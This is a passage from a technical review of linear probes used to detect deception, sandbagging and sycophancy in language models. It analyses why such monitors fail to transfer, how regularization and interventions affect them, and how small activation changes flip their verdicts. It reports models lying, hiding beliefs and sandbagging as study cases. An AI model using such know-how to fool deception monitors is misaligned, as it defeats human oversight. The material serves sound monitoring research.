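Every component with a nonzero weight has some class gap, but it may still cancel noise. In the worked example, the first principal component is about 0.75x₁ + 0.66x₂ and the second is about 0.66x₁ − 0.75x₂. The second subtracts the shared noise and has an AUROC of 0.96 by itself. If the correlation between x₁ and x₂ reverses in new data, the full probe drops to 0.64, as before, but the first component alone reaches 0.98. A search with target labels would therefore drop the second component and greatly improve transfer, even though the data contain no spurious cue.

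Subtracting shared noise produces a direction with little variance, so failed cancellation should mostly affect low-variance components. In Yoo and Skapars' study, however, ten of the 15 components that the roleplaying probe weighted most are among the first 12 by variance. Of the search's 35 choices across the three targets, only two are among those 15, and most are well down the variance order. Yoo and Skapars ranked the components by weight times standard deviation, which under the rule above equals the class gap in standard deviations. The search therefore mostly avoided the components along which honest and deceptive roleplaying differ most, which suggests spurious cues rather than failed cancellation.

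The AUROC below 0.5 on sandbagging supports the same conclusion. Extra noise alone can't produce it, just as it couldn't produce the AUROC of 0.28 in the truthfulness experiments. The roleplaying weights on those components must have had the wrong sign overall for sandbagging.

Noise-fitted weights may also contribute. With so few roleplaying responses, a component with no signal will typically show a gap of about 0.15 standard deviations by chance. The components that the search selected mostly have smaller gaps in the roleplaying data than those it did not select, so their weights are more likely to be partly due to chance.

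This makes the search results harder to interpret, because target labels can make even random weights useful. Suppose the roleplaying weights all had the same size and random signs, and the target's signal were spread evenly over uncorrelated components. About half the signs would be correct by chance. A perfect search that kept only those components would preserve half the squared signal-to-noise ratio, which would give an AUROC of about 0.86 on the reports and 0.79 on sandbagging. The actual search did better, at 0.929 and 0.832, but a large part of its improvement could have come from the target labels. Testing on held-out parts of the target dataset doesn't remove this advantage.

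Yoo and Skapars' final method avoids the problem because it uses no target data. For each component, they showed GPT-5-mini the eight roleplaying examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. They asked it to describe the contrast and to rate from 1 to 10 how useful the direction would be for detecting deception elsewhere, with low ratings for surface cues. In two runs, no component scored above 6, and 19 scored 6 both times. On the reports, a probe using those 19 closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the search, and on sandbagging it closed 25%. It also did better than probes using the 19 components with the most variance or the 81 that GPT-5-mini had not chosen.

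The improvement on the reports is large. The 0.056 improvement on sandbagging is less certain, because each AUROC there has a standard error of about 0.02. A comparison with random sets of 19 components would have shown how much of the benefit came simply from leaving out most of the heavily weighted components.

The ratings were not very consistent. GPT-5-mini described components 4 and 7 in nearly the same way, as a contrast between denying and admitting something, but gave one a 6 and the other a 3. GPT-5-mini also couldn't recognize cancellation, which depends on how a direction varies together with others. It would probably have treated a component that subtracted formality as a surface cue and given it a low rating, whether or not the subtraction still worked.

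As with the truthfulness probes, measuring the class gap and the spread of the scores separately would help to distinguish the effect of cues from that of failed noise cancellation. Yoo and Skapars report only AUROC, and only for one model and one training set.

### Directions taken from personas

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, also limited the directions available to a probe, but took them from separate data. They had Llama-3.2-3B answer ten questions about disclosing awkward information while playing eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and an archivist. They averaged the activations for each character and for a default assistant, then computed the principal components of these averages. The first component cleanly separated the honest characters from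 the deceptive ones.

They then described each response in five deception datasets by its position along the first three components and trained logistic regression on those three numbers. These probes transferred better between most pairs of datasets than probes trained on the full activations did. The largest gains were between datasets where ordinary probes had transferred poorly. Some scores fell when the training and test examples came from the same dataset.

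Removing noise-fitted weights should have raised those scores. Where they fell, the restriction must also have removed something useful within the dataset, such as a cue or a cancelling weight.

The method would tend to remove directions that are useful only for subtracting variation within a class, as well as cues found in only one of the deception datasets. Averaging a character's answers over ten questions smooths out much of the variation between individual responses, so the remaining components mostly describe how characters differ on average. Better transfer therefore doesn't show which of the two was the problem.

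In a similar experiment on sycophancy, the datasets fell into two groups. Ordinary probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them, and the three-number probes improved transfer between the groups. Mahadik and Skapars got broadly similar results with an 8-billion-parameter model, but both models belong to the Llama family.

### Changing the instructions

Developers can change a probe's training data instead of restricting the probe. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 new pairs of honest and dishonest instructions. Some targeted particular kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies. Others varied the phrasing or served as controls. The pair that did best on a small validation set raised mean AUROC on the ten datasets from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best targeted pair separately for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

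The higher figure is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues chose each pair by its performance on the test data. To check how much this mattered, they chose a pair using half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, where it ranked first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated new test sets for 16 known kinds of deception, and the matching probe beat the original on 12. Matching instructions to the kind of lie therefore seems to help, but not reliably.

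The benefit may also depend on the model. Cooney and colleagues trained probes with the targeted instructions on 31 models and found a median balanced accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the original pair. One Qwen model improved from 0.84 to 0.92, while another fell from 0.95 to 0.82.

In these experiments, every example in a class has the same instruction, so the variation within a class comes only from the factual statements. Changing the instructions therefore mainly changes δ, while changing the statements mainly changes Σ. As on Gemma, the instructions explained most of the variation in AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B (71.0%, compared with 4.5% for the choice of statements).

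This suggests that the class difference mattered much more than the training noise. But all the training sets consisted of short factual statements, so the test covered only a narrow range of noise. None had the varied tone, length and format of real conversations, so a probe trained on any of them had little chance to learn to cancel that variation.

The largest improvement was on a dataset from MASK, a benchmark that gives models a reason to lie about facts they know. AUROC rose from 0.374 with the original instructions to 0.697 with instructions about dishonesty under pressure. The original score was below 0.5, so the main problem must have been the class difference, and changing the instructions is a sensible way to address that.

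### Adding variation in style

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) instead changed the noise, by varying the style of the text. It tested probes on Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the style changed. Probes trained on several styles had a mean AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not seen.

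The worked example shows how this could happen. If all the training texts are equally formal, c is constant and there is no shared noise to subtract. The best weights are then (1, 0), the same as the class-mean difference, and the training AUROC is 0.998. If formality varies in new texts as it did in the original example, this probe's AUROC falls to 0.75.

Now suppose that formality also varies in the training texts, equally in both classes. Training can then give x₂ a negative weight because it tracks the unwanted variation, and the weights become (1, −0.94). AUROC on the varied texts rises to 0.98. Even if formality varies in only a tenth of the training examples, the weights become (1, −0.62) and AUROC reaches 0.93. The earlier probe failed because it had no cancelling weights, which improve transfer here.

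A probe can cancel the effect of an unfamiliar style only if that style changes the activations in much the same way as the training styles did. If poetry shifts the activations in a direction that no training style did, nothing in training would have led the probe to learn a weight that cancels the shift.

The same result could also occur if style was a spurious cue in the clean data, where deceptive texts may have happened to differ in style from honest ones. Adding every style to both classes would then improve transfer by removing that cue. A difference-of-means probe trained on the augmented data could distinguish the two explanations, because its transfer should improve only if style was a spurious cue.

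*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* also found that probes using a single dimension reached only 0.61 to 0.80 AUROC, while probes using five or more recovered the signal. The paper treats this as evidence against a single direction for deception. But noise cancellation can also make several dimensions necessary when there is only one signal. In the worked example, only x₁ contains the signal, but the best probe also needs x₂.

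### When different probes fail in the same way

*Beyond Liars' Bench* trained several kinds of probe on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four datasets of lies by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table gives AUROCs for activations taken 20% and 66% of the way through the model. The last column is for a probe trained on half of each test dataset, using activations after a follow-up question.

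| What the model lies about | Logistic, 20% | Mass-mean, 20% | Logistic, 66% | Mass-mean, 66% | Trained on test dataset, 66% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own identity or properties | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Answers to questions on hazardous topics | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it has hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.95 |

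Logistic regression did clearly better on lies about identity, the one dataset where transfer worked reasonably well at both depths. This suggests that adjusting for noise helped there. On denials of hazardous knowledge, both methods scored far below 0.5, so the direction of the class difference must have reversed between training and test.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* similarly suggests that the model represents a plain fabrication and a denial made under safety pressure in opposite ways along the direction the probe learned. The probe might also have learned something like refusal or caution, which could be more common in the honest examples in the training data but in the deceptive examples in the test data.

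The results for hazardous questions are less reliable because some labels may be wrong. When Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check the corresponding dataset for Llama-3.3-70B, the checking model's classifications did not match the labels for 34% of the responses marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest.

Training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations didn't give the best result for logistic regression on any of the four test datasets. This is consistent with the benefit of mixing styles. A new style that appears equally in both classes adds variation for the probe to cancel without changing δ much, but a new type of lie may have a different δ, and averaging the two can weaken both.

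Changing the weights of a linear probe may not be enough to make it detect new kinds of lies. Anthropic elicited lies from open-weight models in 12 settings and fine-tuned the same models to classify whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies used in training, but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Fine-tuning could change the model's own processing, so the limits of a linear probe can't fully explain the weaker results on other kinds of lies. The fine-tuned models could still have learned cues, or ways of reducing noise, that worked only for the lies in training.

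### Removing evidence from the text

A probe may also succeed by detecting evidence already in the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested this for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias by removing the tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts and written reasoning. AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

The study also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. Probes scored 0.58 on the biased models, compared with 0.74 when the text contained evidence of the behaviour. On the sandbagging models they scored 0.51, compared with 0.89. Noise alone would explain the sandbagging result only if the spread of the scores grew about 49-fold, so a missing cue is a far more plausible explanation. For bias, the spread would need to grow only about threefold, so noise could account for more of the loss.

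The probes may also have had less to find, because a model trained to behave deceptively may not hold the belief it appears to hide. Cooney and colleagues tried to avoid this by training models whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief while their final answers denied it. They trained a new probe for each model, using Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method, and scored only the final answers. The median AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.91 on lies the researchers had induced with instructions.

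Doubling the score's spread would be enough to produce that drop, so failed cancellation could realistically explain it, but so could a smaller class gap. The threshold transferred worse than the ranking. Median balanced accuracy was 0.52, although an AUROC of 0.75 would allow about 0.68 with a well-chosen threshold if the scores were normally distributed.

For one of the behaviours, hiding knowledge of the user's gender, Cooney and colleagues also tested a model that had been instructed to do it but not trained to. The probe's AUROC was still only 0.68. Their own "did you lie?" probe reached 0.90 to 0.93 on the same task, possibly because it is always applied to the answer to the same question, which leaves less unrelated variation. The higher score may also reflect its training data, which included models that lied and then denied it, a closer match to the behaviour in the test.

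## Experiments with regularization and with interventions on the model

Transfer experiments can't show how much harm cancelling weights do, because a spurious cue can also lower AUROC. To test the weights more directly, researchers can strengthen the regularization penalty and see which weights shrink, or change a model's activations along a probe's direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

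### What a ridge penalty does to each direction

The effect of a ridge penalty is easiest to work out for a probe that fits its target by least squares. The target f can be a number, such as a year, or a label coded as +1 and −1. Centre the activations and the target at zero and describe each of the n activations by its principal components. These are uncorrelated, so the fit splits into a separate problem for each component. If example j has the value zⱼ on a component, the best weight for that component minimizes

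∑ⱼ (w zⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by n gives

w = (covariance with the target) / (variance + λ/n)

*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) uses this formula to explain why unpenalized probes favour quiet directions, along which the activations hardly vary. In a finite sample, a component unrelated to the target will still have a nonzero covariance with it, typically of size σσ_f/√n, where σ and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the target. Without a penalty, the fit divides this covariance by σ², so the weight is about σ_f/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ shrinks.

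Suppose there are 8,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. A useless component gets a weight of about 0.01 if its standard deviation is 1, but about 1.1 if its standard deviation is 0.01. A useful component with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.3 with the target gets a weight of only 0.3. A penalty of λ = 10,000 adds 1.25 to every variance, which reduces the useful component's weight to 0.13 and the low-variance useless component's weight to less than 0.0001.

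Inflated weights affect the scores less than their size suggests. Each useless component adds about σ_f²/n to the variance of the score, however small its own variance is. But there can be thousands of useless components, and together they can determine the direction of the weight vector.

If λ is very large, λ/n is much larger than every variance, so the denominators are nearly equal. Each weight is then proportional to the covariance with the target. For a two-class label, this covariance is proportional to the gap between the class means, so the probe becomes the class-mean difference δ. Strengthening the penalty moves the probe from Σ⁻¹δ towards δ. Logistic regression also ends at δ, but follows a slightly different path.

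### A penalty in the worked example

In the worked example, a penalty adds the same amount to both variances on the diagonal of Σ. Adding 4 to each gives

w ∝ (8.25, −4) ∝ (1, −0.48)

which is about half the cancelling weight of the unpenalized probe. The table shows the AUROC for several penalties, on the training distribution and after two of the earlier changes to the noise.

| Added to each variance | Weights | Same as in training | Variance of c rises from 4 to 16 | x₁ and x₂ become uncorrelated |
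|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.94) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| 1 | (1, −0.76) | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 4 | (1, −0.48) | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 16 | (1, −0.20) | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| No limit (class-mean difference) | (1, 0) | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

With 4 added, the probe falls between the two extremes in every column. It gains 0.04 if the correlation disappears, but it loses 0.09 on the training distribution and more than 0.2 if the shared noise gets stronger. So a penalty helps a probe when the correlation breaks, but hurts it when the correlation holds, even if the noise changes in strength.

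The principal components explain the loss. The second component, roughly 0.66x₁ − 0.75x₂, subtracts the shared noise, so its variance is only 0.72, compared with 8.8 for the first. Adding 4 to each variance cuts the weight on the second component by 85% and the weight on the first by only 31%.

Successful noise cancellation leaves a low-variance direction, and the probe's weight on that direction is useful. Chance correlations also get their largest weights on low-variance directions. The penalty shrinks both kinds of weight alike, because the amount of shrinkage depends only on the variance. More data can separate them, since only the noise-fitted weights shrink as the sample grows. If a stronger penalty improves a probe's transfer, the improvement alone doesn't show which kind of weight was hurting it.

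### Directions that predict well but do not affect the model

Emneby and colleagues tested how the penalty affects interventions. They compared an unpenalized probe, a ridge probe and a direction from distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS adjusts a direction until changing the activations along it changes the model's output as intended, whereas probes are trained to predict the target.

Their first test used a toy transformer with four layers and 64 dimensions. Other researchers had trained it to predict the next symbol from a random process with three hidden states. To predict well, the network has to track the probability of each hidden state, given the symbols so far. These probabilities were the probes' target. Bayes' rule gives their exact values, as well as the correct output after any change to them. The probes were fitted to every possible sequence of one to eight symbols, so there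 was no sampling error.

The second test used Llama-2-7B and 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", with the person's true birth year as the target. To test a direction, Emneby and colleagues took two people, say one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s, and replaced the first person's value along that direction with the second's. If the model uses the direction to predict birth years, its predicted decade should move towards the 1980s.

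The table gives mean squared errors. Intervention error measures how far the model's output was from the correct output after the intervention. The ridge probes use the penalty that minimized this error.

| Model | Direction | Prediction error | Intervention error | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer | Unpenalized | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
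| Toy transformer | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Toy transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Unpenalized | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The unpenalized probes predicted best on the data they were fitted to, but interventions along them did almost nothing. On Llama, the error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probes came close to DAS in both direction and effect, although their fitting used interventions only to choose λ from about a dozen values.

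The size of the interventions explains part of this result. Swapping two people's values moves the activations only as far as those people differ along the direction. Judging by the variances, an average swap along Llama's unpenalized direction is about 7% as long as one along the ridge direction. The unpenalized direction is also nearly at right angles to the DAS direction, so the swap produces less than 1% as much movement along the DAS direction. Emneby and colleagues had a good reason to keep the changes natural, since larger ones can push a model into states that never normally occur. But the test shows only that natural variation along the direction has little effect, and larger changes might have more.

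They also checked whether the unpenalized Llama probe had spread a useful direction over many components. They ran DAS using only the 100 components with the largest weights, which accounted for 35% of the squared length of the weight vector, and still found no direction that changed the output.

On both models, the intervention error fell as the penalty grew and then rose again, possibly because too strong a penalty replaces one kind of noise-fitted weight with another. Llama's highest-variance component has a variance of 25,570, so by chance alone it would typically have a covariance of about 1.8 with the target in 8,000 examples. An informative component with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 has a covariance of 1. A moderate penalty still divides the first covariance by more than 25,000 and the second by much less, but an extreme penalty divides both by nearly the same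 number, which leaves the noise component with the larger weight. The class-mean difference in raw units has the same weakness.

### What the held-out data show

Emneby and colleagues repeated both experiments with a fifth of the data held out. On Llama, the unpenalized probe's error rose from 0.05 on training data to 0.38 on held-out data, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28.

Noise-fitted weights can account for this rise. In standard theory, for least squares with d weights and n examples, the training error is about 1 − d/n times the error of the best possible linear probe, and the error on new data is about 1/(1 − d/n) times it. Here d is 4,096 and n is 6,400, and both observed errors imply that the best linear probe has an error of about 0.14, half the ridge probe's 0.28. The penalty that worked best for interventions therefore also seems to have removed a good deal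 of real predictive information, some of which may have come from cancelling weights.

This is compatible with another of their measurements. They estimated each component's covariance with birth year from 4,000 prompts, and 3,976 of the 4,096 estimates were within three standard errors of zero. That would happen if most components were unrelated to the target, but it could also happen if their correlations were too small to detect individually. An average correlation of 0.006 per component would be enough to make up the missing 0.14, and the standard error of each correlation was about 0.016.

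On the toy transformer, the unpenalized probe still predicted better on held-out sequences, with an error of 0.00043 compared with 0.0049 for the ridge probe, but it had no causal effect. Its weights can't be mainly fitted to noise, because they work on new data. They may cancel noise, or they may pick up traces of the target that the network doesn't use. Emneby and colleagues leave the source of these correlations open.

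The toy result is harder to generalize because a single component, with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, accounts for 91.5% of the squared length of the unpenalized weights. That component's standard deviation, about 10⁻⁹, is smaller than the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic on numbers near 1, so much of the weight vector's direction may be a numerical artefact.

The study is also limited as evidence about lie detectors. Its targets are continuous numbers, whereas most probes classify, and it includes only one full-sized language model. It doesn't test lying or test any probe on a distribution other than the one it was fitted to.

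### Why intervene along the class-mean difference?

Marks and Tegmark's interventions worked better with δ than with logistic regression weights on their 13B model. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, offers a mathematical explanation in a blog post. Suppose the model uses some concept related to our labels, such as an internal representation of truth, and reads it from the activations with unknown weights β. The argument assumes only that this readout, β · x plus a constant, predicts our labels better than a constant guess.

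So β · δ must be positive. Otherwise, the readout's average score would be no higher for true statements than for false ones. The usual loss functions are convex, so replacing each score with its class average can't increase the expected loss. But class averages that are equal or in the wrong order do no better than a constant score, which contradicts the assumption that the readout does better than a constant.

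Adding a vector u to the activations changes the readout by β · u. If u points along δ, the change is always positive. If u has any component at right angles to δ, some permitted β weights that component negatively enough to make the change negative. So δ is the only direction guaranteed to move the model's concept in the intended direction.

In the worked example, every permitted readout is a positive multiple of (1, b) for some b. Adding δ = (2, 0) to the activations raises the readout (1, b) by 2, whatever b is. Adding the probe's weights (1, −0.94) changes the same readout by 1 − 0.94b, which is negative if b is above 1.06.

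The guarantee covers only the sign of the change, and the change could be tiny. It also allows for readouts that a trained model is unlikely to use. If later layers read the concept efficiently, β may be close to Σ⁻¹δ, and the most effective intervention of a fixed length is then along β itself. The argument doesn't cover side effects or detection. EleutherAI notes that δ seems to detect concepts robustly when the data change, but leaves the explanation to future work.

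The theorem takes the labels' class means as given, but these can include a spurious cue. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately added one in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They built steering vectors for ten concepts by subtracting the average of all the class means from the target concept's mean. They did this once with topics in their natural proportions and once with about 90% of the examples from a single group of topics. The skew lowered the steering score from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the resulting vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction.

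When Xenos and colleagues removed the topic direction explicitly, the score returned to 0.583. Their own method, which doesn't need topic labels, reached 0.543. It keeps only the vector's components along directions in which examples of the target concept spread further from the overall mean than examples of other concepts. Topic was a spurious cue here, not a cancelling weight, so a direction without cancelling weights can still contain spurious cues.

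A smaller comparison found only a slight advantage for δ in steering. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards six behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. The difference of means beat a linear probe on three, tied on two and lost on one. The largest gap was 38% to 24%, with only 50 prompts per behaviour.

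### Is causal inertness a fault in a detector?

A direction that has no effect on the model is useless for steering and misleading as an explanation of how the model works, but it is less clear that the lack of effect matters for detection.

The main argument for treating it as a fault when a probe's direction has no effect on the model's answers is that the probe may be unreliable. If an answer depends on a direction, the model can't easily change the answer without also changing its activations along that direction. If the direction is only a by-product, nothing in the computation keeps it linked to lying when the prompts change or developers train the model further. And if pushing the activations along the probe's class difference doesn't make the model more deceptive, the probe may be detecting something other than lying, such as the phrasing of an instruction.

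A lie detector only has to predict lying, and a feature can help it do so without causing lying, just as a barometer predicts storms without causing them. A feature used only to cancel noise should have no causal effect on lying. In the worked example, x₂ contains no information about lying, so changing it alone shouldn't make a model more deceptive. Yet adding x₂ to the probe raises the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.98. A developer who kept only the directions with a causal effect would discard x₂ and lose that improvement.

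A direction that has a causal effect is not necessarily a good detector. On Llama-2-7B, the DAS direction accounted for only 31% of the variation in birth year, compared with 75% for the ridge probe.

Tiwari and colleagues separated the two properties in a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B. The logistic regression weights depended heavily on the penalty, so they instead used a truth direction that earlier researchers had derived by predicting activations from labels, which makes it closer to an activation pattern than to probe weights. Removing this direction from the activations changed the model's true-or-false answer on 18% of statements, so the direction as a whole affects the model.

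They then removed individual sparse autoencoder features. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the direction changed 6% of answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly both for alignment and for the model's sensitivity to them changed 12%, although this shifted the probe's score less than a third as much. Removing 16 random features changed about 1%. So the features that most affect a probe's score need not be the ones that most affect the model. Part of the gap arose because ranking by alignment ignores how strongly each feature is active. Removing the 16 features that contributed most to the score changed 18% of answers.

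It makes more sense to test the two parts of a probe separately. If a probe detects something that the model uses, intervening along δ should change the model's behaviour. Intervening along the component at right angles to δ need not change behaviour, because that component serves to reduce the spread of scores within each class. It can be tested by measuring that spread on new data. If intervening along the whole weight vector has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the probe detects nothing the model uses, because the component at right angles to δ can make up nearly all of the vector's length.

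### Choosing a penalty in practice

Most researchers choose the penalty by accuracy on held-out examples from the training distribution. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, turn this into a standard procedure for logistic regression. They standardize the activations, try 100 penalties from strongest to weakest, and keep the one with the best validation accuracy, choosing the strongest if several tie.

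Across six models and six datasets, the tuned probes were on average 3.1 percentage points more accurate at their best layer than probes with a fixed weak penalty, and 4.0 points more accurate than the difference of means. The advantage over the difference of means depended on the data. With Llama-3.1-8B, the tuned probes reached 99.5% accuracy on simple statements about cities, compared with 97.9% for the difference of means. On a more varied set of true and false statements, the accuracies were 88.6% and 81.2%. All the probes were tested on the same kind of data they were trained on.

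Tuning also made the weights more stable. Gao and colleagues refitted each probe 20 times, leaving out a random fifth of the examples each time. The median cosine between refits was 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with the fixed one. They explain this with a model in which the weights have a component of length α along the true direction and a component of length σ at right angles to it. Two probes fitted to separate samples then have a cosine of about α²/(α² + σ²), so shrinking σ makes them agree more. But the model assumes that activations vary equally and independently in every direction. Under that assumption, there is no shared noise to subtract, so everything at right angles to the true direction is error. The model therefore explains how a penalty removes weights fitted to noise, but not how it affects useful cancelling weights.

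Choosing the penalty by validation on the training distribution tends to keep cancelling weights. These weights, like weights on spurious cues, still help on the validation examples because those examples have the same correlations as the training examples. Weights fitted to noise fail on any fresh data, so they lower validation accuracy and lead to a stronger penalty. In the worked example, validation would favour no penalty at all, which would produce the probe that falls to 0.69 when the correlation disappears.

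The chosen penalty therefore mainly reflects the amount of noise-fitting, and its strength varies widely. *Telling FIBS* (2026) studied probes for sabotage and deception. It tuned weight decay, which is closely related to the ridge penalty, by validation loss, and none of the selected probes used any. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) found that probes with a very strong penalty detected hallucinations best on all three of its datasets.

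Many deception datasets are so easy to separate that a wide range of penalties gives nearly perfect validation accuracy. The tie-breaking rule of Gao and colleagues then determines the penalty, and it moves the probe towards δ without lowering validation accuracy. That seems a sensible default if developers expect the correlations in the noise to change, but it can backfire if the noise only gets stronger, as the worked example shows.

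Validation is even harder when there are only a few examples of deception. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, used a fixed penalty for their main results, because a developer with a few confirmed cases needs all of them for training. They trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples, with either an equal number of negative examples or many more. For the five best probes, the extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam emails and 0.055 on dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost disappeared.

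The extra negatives may have helped because they show how activations vary within a class, which is what a probe needs in order to learn cancelling weights. They can't do much to locate the mean of the positive class. The benefit was much less clear on spam text messages, a different distribution from the training emails. AUROC rose by 0.012, but recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 0.031. Some of the cancellation may have worked only for emails. Tyagi and Heimersheim did not test difference-of-means probes or linear discriminant analysis, which would have helped to check this.

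The most useful experiment would vary the penalty and measure how well a deception probe transfers at each value, but no published study appears to report one. Natarajan and colleagues came closest. They swept λ and scored the probes on 150 held-out responses from three other deception datasets, but they report only the best value, λ = 1. In Yoo and Skapars's component-selection experiment, keeping the highest-variance components, which is roughly what a ridge penalty does, matched their search on only one of three targets. This hints that a stronger penalty might not help much on the other two.

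If AUROC on the new data falls as the penalty grows, the cancelling weights still cancel noise there. If it rises, the weights could be failing to cancel noise or the probe could be relying on a spurious cue, so researchers would also need to report the class gap and the spread of the scores at each penalty.

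## Evidence from adversarial pressure on probes

The regularization penalty also affects how easily a small change in the activations can change a probe's classification, which matters when a person or a training process is working against the probe. Cancelling weights make a probe more sensitive to such changes because they lengthen the weight vector w, but they also remove noise, which keeps more examples away from the threshold.

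### The robustness margin

If the threshold is at a score of zero, the smallest change that alters the verdict on an activation x has length

margin = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. A change of length r moves the score by at most r‖w‖, and it does so only if it points along w.

In the worked example, the deceptive class has its mean at (1, 0) and the threshold lies halfway between the classes. When the class-mean difference δ is used as a probe, the margin, or distance from this mean to the threshold, is 1. The fitted probe (1, −0.94) gives the mean the same score, but its weight vector has length 1.37, so the margin is only 0.73. The smallest change to the mean that flips the fitted probe's classification lowers x₁ by 0.53 and raises x₂ by 0.50. Almost half of the drop in the score comes from x₂, which contains no information about lying.

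With the threshold halfway between the classes, the margin at the class means is half the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between w and δ. At the median cosines of 0.30 and 0.23 that Mehrafarin and Konstas measured, a fitted probe would have less than a third of the margin, in raw units, of a probe that points along δ.

The margin shrinks further when a probe fits noise by putting weight on quiet directions, along which activations barely vary. In the earlier calculation with 8,000 examples, a useful component had a weight of 0.3, and a useless one with a standard deviation of 0.01 had a weight of about 1.1. Adding the useless component cuts the margin to about a quarter of its original size. Scores on ordinary data hardly change, so a normal accuracy test would not reveal the problem.

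A smaller margin at the class means does not make a probe worse under every attack, however. Suppose an adversary can move each activation up to a fixed distance in whichever direction hurts the probe most. The two probes in the worked example then have the following accuracies:

| Largest change allowed | Fitted probe (1, −0.94) | Class-mean difference (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 69% |
| 0.25 | 83% | 64% |
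| 0.5 | 67% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 48% | 55% |
| 1 | 30% | 50% |

The fitted probe is more accurate than the probe without cancellation until the changes reach a length of about 0.64, where both are right 57% of the time. The probe without cancellation does worse on smaller changes because noise has already pushed many examples close to its threshold or past it. For any given size of change, the best linear probe can be found by adding some constant to the diagonal of Σ, as a ridge penalty does. For changes of length 0.5, the best probe's weights are about (1, −0.83), so it keeps most of the cancelling weight.

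### The Gaussian argument

The idea that weighting by the inverse covariance creates this sensitivity comes from research on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, often too slightly for people to notice, to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that classifiers are vulnerable because they use patterns that do predict the label but that small changes can reverse.

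The theory covers two classes with normally distributed inputs, opposite means μ and −μ, and the same covariance Σ. The best classifier has the weights Σ⁻¹μ, which is the direction linear discriminant analysis gives. It effectively measures a change by Mahalanobis distance, which divides the length of a step by the standard deviation of the data along that step. The adversary's limit is on ordinary length, so a short step in a direction where the data vary little uses little of that limit but is long by the classifier's measure.

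Their first theorem measures the damage when the adversary pays a price C for the size of the change. Each direction with variance v adds

[Cv / (Cv − 1)]² − 1

to the loss. In the worked example, the variance is 8.25 along the diagonal (1, 1) and 0.25 along (1, −1). With C = 8, the noisy diagonal adds 0.03 and the quiet one adds 3. If the same total variance were spread evenly, the two directions together would add only 0.12.

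The formula doesn't contain μ, because the loss measures how well the fitted distributions describe the data, not how often the classifier is wrong. A quiet direction counts as a vulnerability even if the classifier gives it no weight. The theorem therefore identifies directions that could make a classifier fragile but doesn't show how much of a particular probe's fragility comes from cancelling weights.

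Ilyas and colleagues also analysed adversarial training, which fits a classifier to the worst permitted version of each example. For small enough changes, it leaves the class means as they are but replaces each variance v with

v/2 + a + √(av + v²/4)

where a grows with the strength of the adversary. This adds between a and 2a to every variance, much as a ridge penalty adds a constant. Their last theorem shows that the largest possible angle between the weights and the class-mean difference then becomes smaller.

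### Cancelling weights or useless ones?

The features in this theory are supposed to predict the label, which a suppressor such as x₂ does not do. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) points out that the theory's definitions allow something closer to a suppressor. A mixture of a useful, robust feature and a useless, fragile one counts as useful but fragile.

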